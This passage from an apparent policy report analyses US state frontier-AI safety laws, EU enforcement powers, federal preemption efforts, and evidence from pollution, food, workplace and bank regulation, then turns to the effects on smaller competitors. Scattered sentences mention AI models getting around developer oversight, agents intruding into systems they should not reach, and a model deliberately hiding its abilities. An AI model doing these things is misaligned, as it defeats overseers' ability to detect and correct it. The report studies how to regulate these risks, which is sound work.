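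| Highest fine for a company with $500 million in revenue | 0.2 percent of revenue | 0.6 percent | 0.6 percent | 3 percent or slightly more |
| Highest fine for the incumbent, with $80 billion | 0.00125 percent of revenue | 0.00375 percent | 0.00375 percent | 3 percent, or $2.4 billion |

The largest fine in Illinois, $3 million, equals about 20 minutes of the incumbent's revenue. It would not deter the incumbent from starting the 5,000 agents a month early if doing so helped its research at all. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million might pay for several safety researchers, so the maximum fine is a greater burden on the smallest companies the law covers.

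The total could be higher if a company broke several rules. The Illinois act does not explain how to count violations. If a framework promised a check on each agent and the company skipped all 5,000 checks, an aggressive attorney general could claim 5,000 violations, with a maximum combined fine of almost $15 billion. A judge would probably refuse to impose that much, since the act ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The laboratory does not face these fines in Illinois or the other two states, even though the Illinois ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers it too.

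Publicity may therefore matter more than the fines. The incumbent could lose customers after a published report that it had ignored its own safety rules. If it is a listed company, investors misled by its earlier statements might also sue.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026 to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division and, according to Crowell & Moring, will also propose policy and give technical help to the office's other investigators. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. In late November, five weeks before the act was due to take effect, the office was still recruiting attorneys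 for the unit. Those attorneys will also have to enforce rules on companion chatbots, data security and intimate images, which are likely to produce many more complaints than frontier models do.

Attorneys general can also use consumer protection laws that apply to every business. A few states have filed or are considering cases over AI agents that intruded into other companies' websites, according to Legal 500. These cases do not depend on what a developer wrote in its framework, but they come after the intrusion.

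### What the EU's AI Office can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the interface that customers use or by obtaining the source code, and it may appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk or, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies false information, refuses access or ignores an order.

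The Illinois attorney general has to rely on a report from an auditor the company hired. The EU's AI Office can choose its own experts and repeat the company's hacking tests. It can also ask whether the safeguards are adequate, because the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. A company could therefore still break European law even if it fully followed its own framework, if that framework was weak.

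These powers have limits. Providers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The European rules are also aimed mainly at models placed on the market, so the AI Office's reach would be less certain if the 5,000 agents ran only in the incumbent's California offices, on an unreleased model. Illinois law is clearer, because a company's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. The company must also regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state.

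### What could undo the state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right as far as the order itself goes, since it instructs federal officials and does not repeal any statute, but its threats could still persuade a state to give way.

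A state can weaken its own AI law without losing a case, as Colorado did. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt more with uses of AI than with frontier developers. Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version, signed in May 2026, removed many safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change.

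Companies or federal lawyers challenging the frontier laws would probably begin with the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade. DLA Piper notes that California's and Illinois's acts do not specify how much business a developer must do in the state before the rules apply. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were in other states. A state may therefore set conditions on what companies sell there, and the frontier laws would be most open to challenge where they regulate work done entirely in another state.

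Opponents could also challenge the laws on free speech grounds, because the laws make companies publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court decided that parts of a California law on social media probably violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to report how they dealt with hate speech and other disputed categories of content. A requirement to publish a safety framework should be easier to defend, because a framework contains more technical facts and fewer contested opinions, but requiring a company to describe its own "catastrophic risks" is not obviously neutral.

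In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal regulatory schemes preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The statement would not bind the courts, and Illinois's audit requirement seems unlikely to conflict with any federal scheme while no federal law requires audits.

Congress could settle the matter with a valid federal statute, which would override conflicting state law. The first big attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft that would have imposed a three-year block on state laws governing how developers build models. Saxena (2026), in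 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the package to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The lawmakers moved the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they formally introduced on 23 July. That version would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. In return, it would give the federal government stronger powers than any of the states have. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a developer that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

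Schruers wants one national standard because inconsistent rules are expensive, especially for smaller businesses. This argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for the frontier laws, which share most of their definitions and apply their heaviest duties only to large companies. The main differences between the frontier laws are the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and the Illinois audit. The Illinois act does, however, keep rules uniform within the state by barring cities such as Chicago from regulating frontier models.

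The November 2026 elections changed what a federal bill might look like. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would set minimum federal standards, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill.

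Even a federal law that set only a minimum standard could put the Illinois audit in doubt, because a court or agency would have to decide whether the audit was more protective than the federal version. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would judge whether safeguards were adequate, but only at the very largest developers. The Illinois auditors check more companies but ask an easier question, so the decision could reasonably go either way.

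Anticipating federal rules, Illinois lets a developer comply with its act by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard would have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so the voluntary White House Accord would not qualify. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also break Illinois law.

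At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The first Illinois audits are due to begin 13 months after the panel.

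## Evidence that required structures change what companies do

It is too early to know whether the state laws have made AI developers any safer, because even the oldest, California's, has applied only since January 2026. The catastrophes legislators had in mind are also so rare that several years without one would prove little. Stelling and colleagues' scores for twelve developers don't answer the question either, because they measured companies' written promises.

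Other industries have been subject to such rules for longer than AI developers have. Governments have made factories write pollution plans, meat plants analyse their hazards and banks appoint risk officers, and researchers have studied the results.

### When rules about management make sense

Most safety rules require either a specific measure, such as a particular filter on a chimney, or a result, such as a limit on the smoke that comes out of it. A management-based rule instead requires the company to plan for its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain in *Management-Based Regulation* when this kind of rule is the better choice.

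Limiting results works if officials can measure them cheaply. Requiring a particular technology works if companies are much alike and their methods change slowly, because one solution will then suit all of them for years. If officials can neither measure results nor find a common solution, it may be best to require each company to make its own plan, since it knows its operations better than any inspector.

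American meat inspectors were in this position in the 1990s. They checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests detect bacteria, but a plant sometimes has to ship fresh meat before the results come back. The plants also made products as different as raw ground beef and pizza toppings, so no single machine or method would have made them all safe.

Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Nobody can measure how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon. Because there are only a few developers, they may differ less from one another than thousands of food plants do. But their methods change within months, so a particular safeguard might be obsolete before the law requiring it took effect.

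This is more an argument against the other kinds of rule than evidence that management-based rules will work. A company may plan badly, or plan well and ignore the plan. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the company first compares the cost of planning with what it expects to gain from the plan. Once it has a plan, it decides whether carrying it out is worth the money. The state's task depends on what the company would do at each step without a law.

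| Would the company plan anyway? | Would it carry out the plan anyway? | What the state has to enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | European firms that joined a voluntary environmental scheme |
| No | Yes | Planning | Factories that could save money by using fewer toxic chemicals but have never looked into it |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | A manufacturer that looks for savings and finds a way to cut pollution that would cost it money |
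| No | No | Both | Food processors, because customers can rarely trace an illness to one plant |

Frontier developers mostly resemble the food processors, because a developer pays for its own safeguards and delays, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company. The state laws require large developers both to write a framework and to follow it, so legislators chose well in this respect.

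If a law makes companies act on the dangers they find, it also has to make them look for dangers. Otherwise it could do harm by discouraging them from looking. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that a study of its operations will save it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to it on average, so it will pay for one that costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will uncover a public danger that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million fixing. The study's average value is now minus $100,000, even if it costs nothing to carry out, so the company is better off not doing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about developers that avoid looking for dangerous abilities rests on the same calculation.

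### Pollution plans in fourteen states

In the early 1990s, fourteen American states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Under the Massachusetts law, a factory that uses large quantities of these chemicals must analyse how they move through its plant, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. The factory does not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it. Even so, about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

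A survey like this cannot show what the factories would have done without the law. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) had a comparison group, because most states passed no such law. It followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants around the country. Plants in the fourteen states with such a law cut their toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that the difference between regulated plants and comparable unregulated ones was nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals.

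How effective a planning law appears depends heavily on the comparison group. Massachusetts reported that its firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 percent between 1990 and 1999, and gave its planning law part of the credit. But many New England states without a comparable law also cut their toxic emissions by more than the national average.

The study's weak point is its data. Factories report their own releases to a federal inventory, and they need not report a chemical if they use less than a set amount of it. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that reduces its use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can go from reporting thousands of pounds of releases to reporting none. Stavins and Miller (2004) reported in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* that this effect might account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. It would exaggerate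 Bennear's result only if plants in the fourteen states fell below the threshold more often than plants elsewhere, but a planning law might well have encouraged that.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* also examined nearly 6,500 plants and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes had reduced releases by 11 to 15 percent. Together, these results are reasonably good evidence that a state can change what companies do by making them plan, even if they would not have planned otherwise.

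### Safety management in food plants and workplaces

The 1996 American meat rules went further than the pollution laws by requiring plants to follow their plans as well as write them. A plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of production, identifies the points where it can control the danger, and sets a limit for each point. It then records whether it stays within the limits and how it responds when it doesn't.

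The Department of Agriculture tested meat for Salmonella before and after it required the plans. Contamination fell by 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Officials took the samples, so the result doesn't depend on what companies reported. But every plant had to comply, so there was no comparison group, and the department introduced limits on Salmonella at the same time, which may have caused much of the drop.

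The plans were often poor. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them, and 42 had not analysed their hazards completely. Contamination had fallen anyway, perhaps because an incomplete plan is still better than none, or perhaps because plants cleaned up knowing that inspectors would test the meat.

The evidence from chemical plants is weaker. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse how an accident could happen, write operating procedures and audit themselves every three years. Coglianese and Lazer note that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period came before the rule.

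A study of ordinary workplaces is more useful for writing AI rules, because it separates having a safety programme from running one. Since 1991 California has required employers to have a written injury prevention programme, find and fix hazards, train staff, and investigate injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff and colleagues, 2012), written for the research organisation RAND, tracked injury rates at workplaces after inspectors cited them for breaking this rule. Injury rates fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years at workplaces cited for failing to train people, fix hazards or investigate injuries. The study found no such improvement at workplaces cited only for not having the written document, and about 80 percent of the citations were for the document.

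Inspectors do not choose workplaces at random, and a workplace that has just had a bad year often improves even without an inspection. But that problem affects both kinds of citation, so it does not easily explain why injuries fell after only one kind. An employer who has to produce a document can quickly download a template and change nothing else.

### Strong risk managers and required ones

Banks are closer to AI developers in one way, since the danger in both is a rare and very large loss. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how strong and independent the risk managers were at American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. Their index included, among other things, whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how much experience the risk committee had. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had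 fewer bad loans, better returns and less tail risk (the risk of rare, extreme losses) during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less tail risk in the next.

In the 2010 version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies. They controlled for each bank's size, profits and pay incentives, and for any permanent differences between banks. Those controls cannot rule out a change in the directors' attitude to risk. If a bank's directors become more cautious, they may promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the officer will appear to have caused something the directors had already decided to do. The statistical methods reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because risk managers were not randomly assigned to banks.

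The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created conditions closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board by July 2015, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer by January 2015. Most of the banks that needed a committee already had one. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) studied the banks that did not already have one, and found no evidence that either the committee or the officer affected risk.

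They made two comparisons, using data from 2005 to 2018. The first compared banks that the act had forced to change with covered banks that already complied, before and after the change. This was a sensible choice because the act's many other changes for large banks affected both groups. Economists had used the same design to study independent directors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The second comparison was between banks just above the $10 billion line and banks just below it that had no committee.

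The researchers measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, and they also looked at tail risk, the chance of default, derivatives and bad loans. Their own summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports 120 versions of the test. Risk fell significantly in 3 percent of them, rose significantly in 14 percent and did not change significantly in the other 83 percent.

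This is the most direct test of a required committee or officer, and its results are discouraging, but it has limits. Too few banks had close to $50 billion in assets for the researchers to use the second comparison on risk officers. The years after 2010 were also fairly calm for American banks, and a committee that would prevent a disaster in a crisis might make no visible difference in calm years.

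The two bank studies do not necessarily conflict. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the risk managers had, whereas the Dodd-Frank study measured only whether a bank had appointed them. A bank could comply with the act by hiring an officer whom nobody listened to. The evidence cannot show whether this explains the difference. If it does, legislators should write rules about the officer's pay, access to the board and protection from dismissal. If instead cautious banks choose strong risk managers and would have been safer than other banks even without them, better-drafted rules would achieve little.

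*Risk governance*, a study of practices that American banks adopted after regulators intervened, has more encouraging results. Banks whose boards set formal limits on the risks the bank would accept later performed better. This is an association, and banks that adopted the practice enthusiastically may have differed from those that did not, but it suggests that a rule about what the board decides may have more effect than a rule about which committees it has.

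### Willing and unwilling companies

Research on voluntary programmes faces the same difficulty. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency started one for metal finishers, and about 300 firms joined. They could show that they polluted less than in 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston, a law professor, found that many of the improvements had come before the programme began. He found that it had little effect beyond spreading some useful information.

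The evidence on structures required by customers is mixed. Richard Andrews and his colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities, including some that had set up a formal environmental management system because a customer insisted on it. Managers at these facilities reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at facilities with neither the system nor the demand, but not on other measures. The managers were assessing their own facilities, and those who had just spent money on a new system had a reason to judge it favourably.

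Coglianese and Nash, who describe both studies, also quote an environmental consultant who spoke at a workshop they organised. In the consultant's experience, companies that set up a management system because they want to run themselves well get better results than companies that do it under pressure. That is one person's impression, but it fits the difference between the two bank studies.

It should also make people careful about praising the structures AI developers have chosen for themselves. If Anthropic has fewer serious accidents than its rivals over the next five years, the cause may be its trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer, or it may be the attitudes of the people who set them up, which a legislature cannot require of other companies. Bennear's study avoids most of this problem because the states imposed planning on willing and unwilling factories alike.

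### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and customers withdrew their deposits when they heard about the losses. The bank's board had a risk committee, and the bank was large enough that federal rules required it to have a chief risk officer.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had no working chief risk officer for most of 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023), Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left the bank in October, and her successor started in December. Interest rates rose quickly during those months.

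The bank had bought most of the bonds before April 2022, while it still had a risk officer, so the vacancy alone does not explain the failure. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and criticised almost everyone involved. It found that senior managers had failed to manage basic risks and that the directors had failed to hold them to account. When the bank's models showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions.

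The supervisors had foreseen some of this, and when the bank failed it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, about three times as many as similar banks. But the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

This failure shows that a bank can have the required risk committee, lack the required officer for months, and collect warnings without changing course. An AI developer could similarly leave its head of safety's job empty in the months before a major launch, or respond to a worrying test result by redesigning the test. But one failure cannot show that risk committees are useless, because there are no comparable reviews of banks that a committee saved.

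### Compliance for show

American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an effective internal compliance programme. Krawiec (2003) argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that there was little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't. Judges and officials cannot easily tell a programme that works from one that only looks good, so a company has a reason to buy whatever will impress a judge at the lowest cost, which may be a code of conduct, a training video and a hotline.

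Krawiec's explanation is more convincing than the evidence that compliance programmes fail. Companies caught breaking the law often hire more compliance staff, so companies with large programmes may have bad records even if the programmes help. Bennear's results and the RAND study, both published after Krawiec's article, suggest that management requirements can work when they involve more than paperwork.

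Under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, having the right committee does not lower a company's liability, which removes part of the motive that worried Krawiec. The legal defence in the original version of California's SB 813 would have restored that motive. Developers can also gain from looking responsible to customers and investors, and the White House Accord lets them advertise an independent board committee without saying whether it has ever stopped anything.

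### Do these results apply to AI developers?

All these researchers measured concrete outcomes, such as pounds of solvent, contaminated samples, injured workers or swings in a share price. Nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI developer avoided, but officials could track smaller things, such as unfinished tests and the time it took to stop a misbehaving agent.

Even those figures would need careful interpretation. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring can make factories report either more pollution or less, depending on whether officials can check the reports. If New York receives twice as many incident reports in 2028 as in 2027, developers may have become more careless, or they may be reporting incidents more honestly.

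There are also too few developers for most of these methods. Bennear's study covered 31,000 plants, and even Ellul and Yerramilli's covered 74 banks. The American frontier has five to ten companies, nearly all subject to the same laws from the same dates, so researchers will have no proper comparison group. We therefore can't use the percentages from meat plants and factories to estimate how much safer a developer would become, and nobody is likely to produce equivalent figures for AI, however long legislators wait.

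Small failures are fairly common in AI. Users get around safeguards, and agents reach systems they should not touch. The break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a good deal to investigate. Developers can learn from such failures, as a meat plant can learn from a bad sample or an employer can investigate a cut finger before somebody loses a hand. The workplace findings should carry over fairly well to this kind of risk, because a company can find the cause, fix it and see whether the problem returns.

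They apply much less well to a model that helps with a biological weapon or deliberately hides what it can do. There may be no smaller accidents to learn from, and a model that succeeds in hiding its abilities triggers no alert. In these cases a developer is more like Silicon Valley Bank, which could take a growing risk for years and still look healthy.

Food regulators struggled to check the plans they required companies to write, which is a warning for AI regulators. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it regulated, but it had trained them to examine carcasses, so they could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two of the department's offices thought that reviewing all the plans might take up to five more years. The Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor only about once a year. In about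 half of those visits, the production line it had come to inspect was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork instead. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated them.

The chemical safety rules cover more than 25,000 facilities, but AI regulators have far fewer companies to oversee, so New York could eventually assign several specialists to each large developer. Those specialists would need to be skilled, because a company has little reason to write down a hazard that it thinks an inspector will never notice. They should probably also stay with the same company for years. The sociologist Susan Silbey and a colleague observed safety practices inside organisations and found that whether staff saw a regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle depended partly on the staff's own expertise and authority, and partly on how continuous their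 contact with the regulator was.

Rapid technical change is a bigger problem for inspectors than for rules that require companies to plan. Coglianese and Lazer treat such change as a reason to require planning, since a fixed technical standard would soon be out of date. But a meat plant's list of hazards may stay accurate for years, while AI developers replace their major models every few months. If a state took two years to review a developer's framework, the company would already have retired the models it covered. A planning requirement works for AI only if the company has to revise its plan for each important model and someone competent reads the revision promptly.

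Whether planning alone is enough depends on how far the company's interests match the public's. Massachusetts factories could save money on chemicals, so many of them carried out plans that they were free to ignore. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing theft of their models and in making agents that don't damage customers' systems. A law that required them to study those risks might lead them to fix many of them voluntarily. But they have no such interest in holding back a profitable model for three months. For a decision like that, the Dodd-Frank result is the better guide, and a required officer or committee will probably change little unless it has the power to block a release and someone outside the company checks that it can use that power.

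## How organisational rules can help or hurt smaller competitors

A risk officer with real power and an outside auditor who understands the models both cost money. A company with $80 billion in revenue will hardly notice the expense, but a laboratory that hopes to compete with it might. A rule entrenches established firms when it gives them a lasting advantage by burdening new or smaller firms more. Some rules burden established firms more instead, usually because they apply only to the leading companies.

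### Why compliance costs more for a small firm

A company that has to write a safety framework pays lawyers to read the act and engineers to decide which tests to promise. This work costs about the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Other costs grow with the business, such as paying people to examine alerts about a growing number of agents. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, divides the cost of any regulation into these two parts. If a company pays a fixed cost F, plus a further amount v for each dollar of its revenue R, then its cost per dollar of revenue is:

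burden = F / R + v

As the company grows, F / R shrinks and v stays the same. As an invented example, suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year and v is zero. The last column shows the effect of exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Yearly revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 percent of revenue | Nothing |
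| Just over $500 million | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| $50 billion | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent |

Under the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing and has a very slight advantage over the largest firm. It would probably have to give up without the exemption.

Bradford also calculates the revenue below which companies should be exempt. If a rule costs a company a fixed amount F plus v dollars for each dollar of its revenue R, and the public gains b dollars for each dollar of revenue covered, the rule is worth applying to that company only when bR is greater than F + vR. Legislators should therefore exempt companies with revenue below F / (b − v). With a fixed cost of $5 million, a public benefit of 2 cents per dollar and a variable cost of 1 cent per dollar, the threshold is $500 million.

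This calculation assumes that a rule does more good at a bigger company. A minimum wage does, because it helps more people at an employer with a thousand workers than at one with five. The assumption is much less true of frontier AI if size is measured by revenue, because the hypothetical laboratory with $40 million in revenue may have a model as dangerous as the incumbent's. Exempting the laboratory therefore helps competition but sacrifices some safety. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) adds that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because an exemption draws harmful activity towards them. For example, an incumbent might pay an exempt laboratory to run its riskiest experiments. Although the state laws count the revenue of affiliates, the laboratory could remain exempt because an independent contractor is not an affiliate.

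### The cliff at the threshold

An exemption that ends abruptly gives companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. For example, a rule might cost $5 million to follow and apply only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue. At a profit margin of 20 percent, a firm with $500 million in revenue makes $100 million. If its revenue rises to $510 million, it makes $102 million before compliance costs and $97 million after them. Its profit doesn't return to $100 million until revenue reaches $525 million, so any firm between $500 million and $525 million would make more at $500 million.

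In Kaplow's model, the most efficient firms grow well past the size threshold for regulation and accept the rules, the least efficient never reach it, and those in between cluster just below it. He shows that this clustering can be harmless or even useful. Suppose a regulated factory makes 100 units that each do $1 of harm, or $100 in total. If it cuts production to 60 units to escape the rules, and each unit then does $1.50 of harm, the total falls to $90.

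Kaplow shows that a more expensive rule should not necessarily have a higher exemption threshold. A firm that reduces its revenue from $525 million to $500 million to qualify for the exemption saves $5 million in compliance costs but gives up $5 million in profit, so the saving brings society no net benefit. For firms at that margin, the effect on society depends on whether they do more or less harm after they shrink.

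For AI developers, shrinking would rarely reduce the harm much. A developer that turns customers away to keep its sales below $500 million still has a model that could be stolen. But few frontier developers are likely to stay near that threshold for long. A laboratory that doubles its sales every year would go from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month. The threshold matters more to a company with steady sales, which might postpone a contract until January to keep its lighter duties for another year.

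Legislators can phase in compliance costs gradually instead of imposing them all at a single revenue threshold. Compliance might cost one cent for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, until it reached the full $5 million at $1 billion. A firm that makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales would then keep 19 cents after compliance, so it would not gain by staying small.

Real duties are hard to scale smoothly with a firm's size. Bradford points out that a rule requiring one portable toilet for every 50 workers cannot make a firm with one worker provide a fiftieth of a toilet. Similarly, a developer cannot appoint a tenth of a risk officer. But a law could still add duties in steps as revenue grows, for example by requiring a framework at $500 million, an audit every third year at $700 million and a yearly audit at $1 billion. If there were five steps and each cost a firm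 $1 million, the firm would need only $5 million of extra revenue to recover the cost of each one.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows this approach from bank regulation and recommends gradual, predictable steps. He also prefers thresholds that move with the industry, because companies can time their releases around a fixed one. A small firm would find a moving threshold harder to plan for, however. To stop large laboratories from gaining what he calls "compliance moats", he suggests free shared compliance software, which would reduce F directly, and regulatory sandboxes, where start-ups can test products under supervision and lighter rules.

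### How incumbents can gain from a costly rule

A dominant company can try to drive out rivals by selling below cost, but it loses money while it waits for them to leave. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method, which is to raise the rivals' costs. The rivals then sell less, the market price rises, and the dominant company profits immediately, even if no rival leaves. A compulsory product standard can raise rivals' costs at almost no cost to the dominant company.

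A dominant firm profits from a costly rule if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 per customer to the dominant firm's costs and $5 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $3. The dominant firm then earns $2 more on each customer, and its rivals earn $2 less.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that an incumbent can gain from a rule even if it costs the incumbent as much as its rivals, or more. Suppose two developers each earn $30 million a year before fixed costs of $10 million, so each keeps $20 million. Either would earn $100 million before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. A new rule raises each firm's fixed costs to $30 million. Neither can make a profit while both stay, so one leaves and the survivor keeps $70 million. Even if the rule had raised the survivor's fixed costs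 to $79 million, it would keep $21 million, which is more than it made before the rule.

The incumbent has to be confident that the other firm will leave the market first. That is a risky assumption in frontier AI, because investors have funded laboratories through years of losses and would not stop over an extra $20 million in costs. The theory fits better with smaller developers that depend on sales revenue.

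In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued more broadly that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). People now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article did not use the phrase. *Capturing Regulatory Reality* (2016) notes that, in his account, firms can use regulation to keep potential competitors out.

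ProMarket (2021) argues that the theory cannot explain how regulation begins, because industries have opposed too many new regulations. Sam Altman's support for licensing in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that he wanted to shut out rivals. Hviid and Olczak would still advise officials to be suspicious when a company argues for rules that seem to hurt it.

Incumbents may have more influence later, when the detailed standards are written. The six companies behind the White House Accord have promised minimum standards for their internal controls. They might, in good faith, write down what they already do, such as keeping a large monitoring team on duty all night. If legislators then copied that standard into law, the six companies would have no new costs, but a smaller developer would have to hire a night shift.

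### Costs that an exemption does not remove

A law that exempts small firms can still raise their salary costs if it makes larger firms compete for the same staff. Salop and Scheffman cite the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for large, mechanised ones. If six large developers each had to hire 150 more safety researchers, they would need 900 people from a small pool. If that raised salaries from $500,000 to $700,000, an exempt laboratory with 20 safety researchers would pay another $4 million a year.

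Auditors may also be scarce at first, and the largest clients will probably get them. Over time, though, specialists can make compliance cheaper for small firms. Bradford gives the example of standard pension plans, which outside firms design once and sell to many small employers. An auditor with a well-tested method for checking AI safeguards could similarly spread its costs over many clients.

Large companies can pass their duties on to smaller ones by contract. An incumbent that must report serious incidents to New York within 72 hours might require every start-up that builds on its model to report problems within 24 hours and keep detailed logs. A start-up with ten employees has little power to negotiate, and the contract need not exempt companies with low revenue, even if the law does. Some of these terms would be sensible, but legislators who count only the companies the law covers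 will underestimate how many it affects.

Fines can also hurt small firms more than large ones. John Eden, a lawyer at BurgherGray, warned in *New York's RAISE Act: A Critical Assessment* that a $1 million penalty means nothing to a giant but could threaten the survival of a start-up with $50 million in funding. The state laws mostly avoid this problem because their main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Eden's concern about foreign competitors is harder to answer, because a Chinese developer with no American offices could ignore New York's rules while its American rivals paid to follow them.

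### How rules can help smaller firms

Small businesses sometimes seek regulation. Bradford notes that they pushed for the Robinson-Patman Act, an American law on price discrimination, in reaction to competition from chain stores. Rules for frontier developers that apply only above a high revenue or spending threshold also burden just the leaders, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market. The $5 million saving is too small to help a challenger much, but a delay for the incumbent would matter more. If the incumbent had to wait three months for a safety review before launching a model, an exempt laboratory could use that time to win customers.

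Certification can help a newcomer compete with better-known companies. A hospital choosing between an established AI developer and an unknown one has little way to judge their safeguards, so it may pick the famous name. A favourable report from a respected auditor would give the newcomer evidence of its safeguards. Exempting small firms from audits could therefore hurt them if customers came to expect a report that only large companies had. Legislators could let exempt firms volunteer for the same audit, provided that the auditor was strict enough for its approval to be good evidence of a firm's safeguards.

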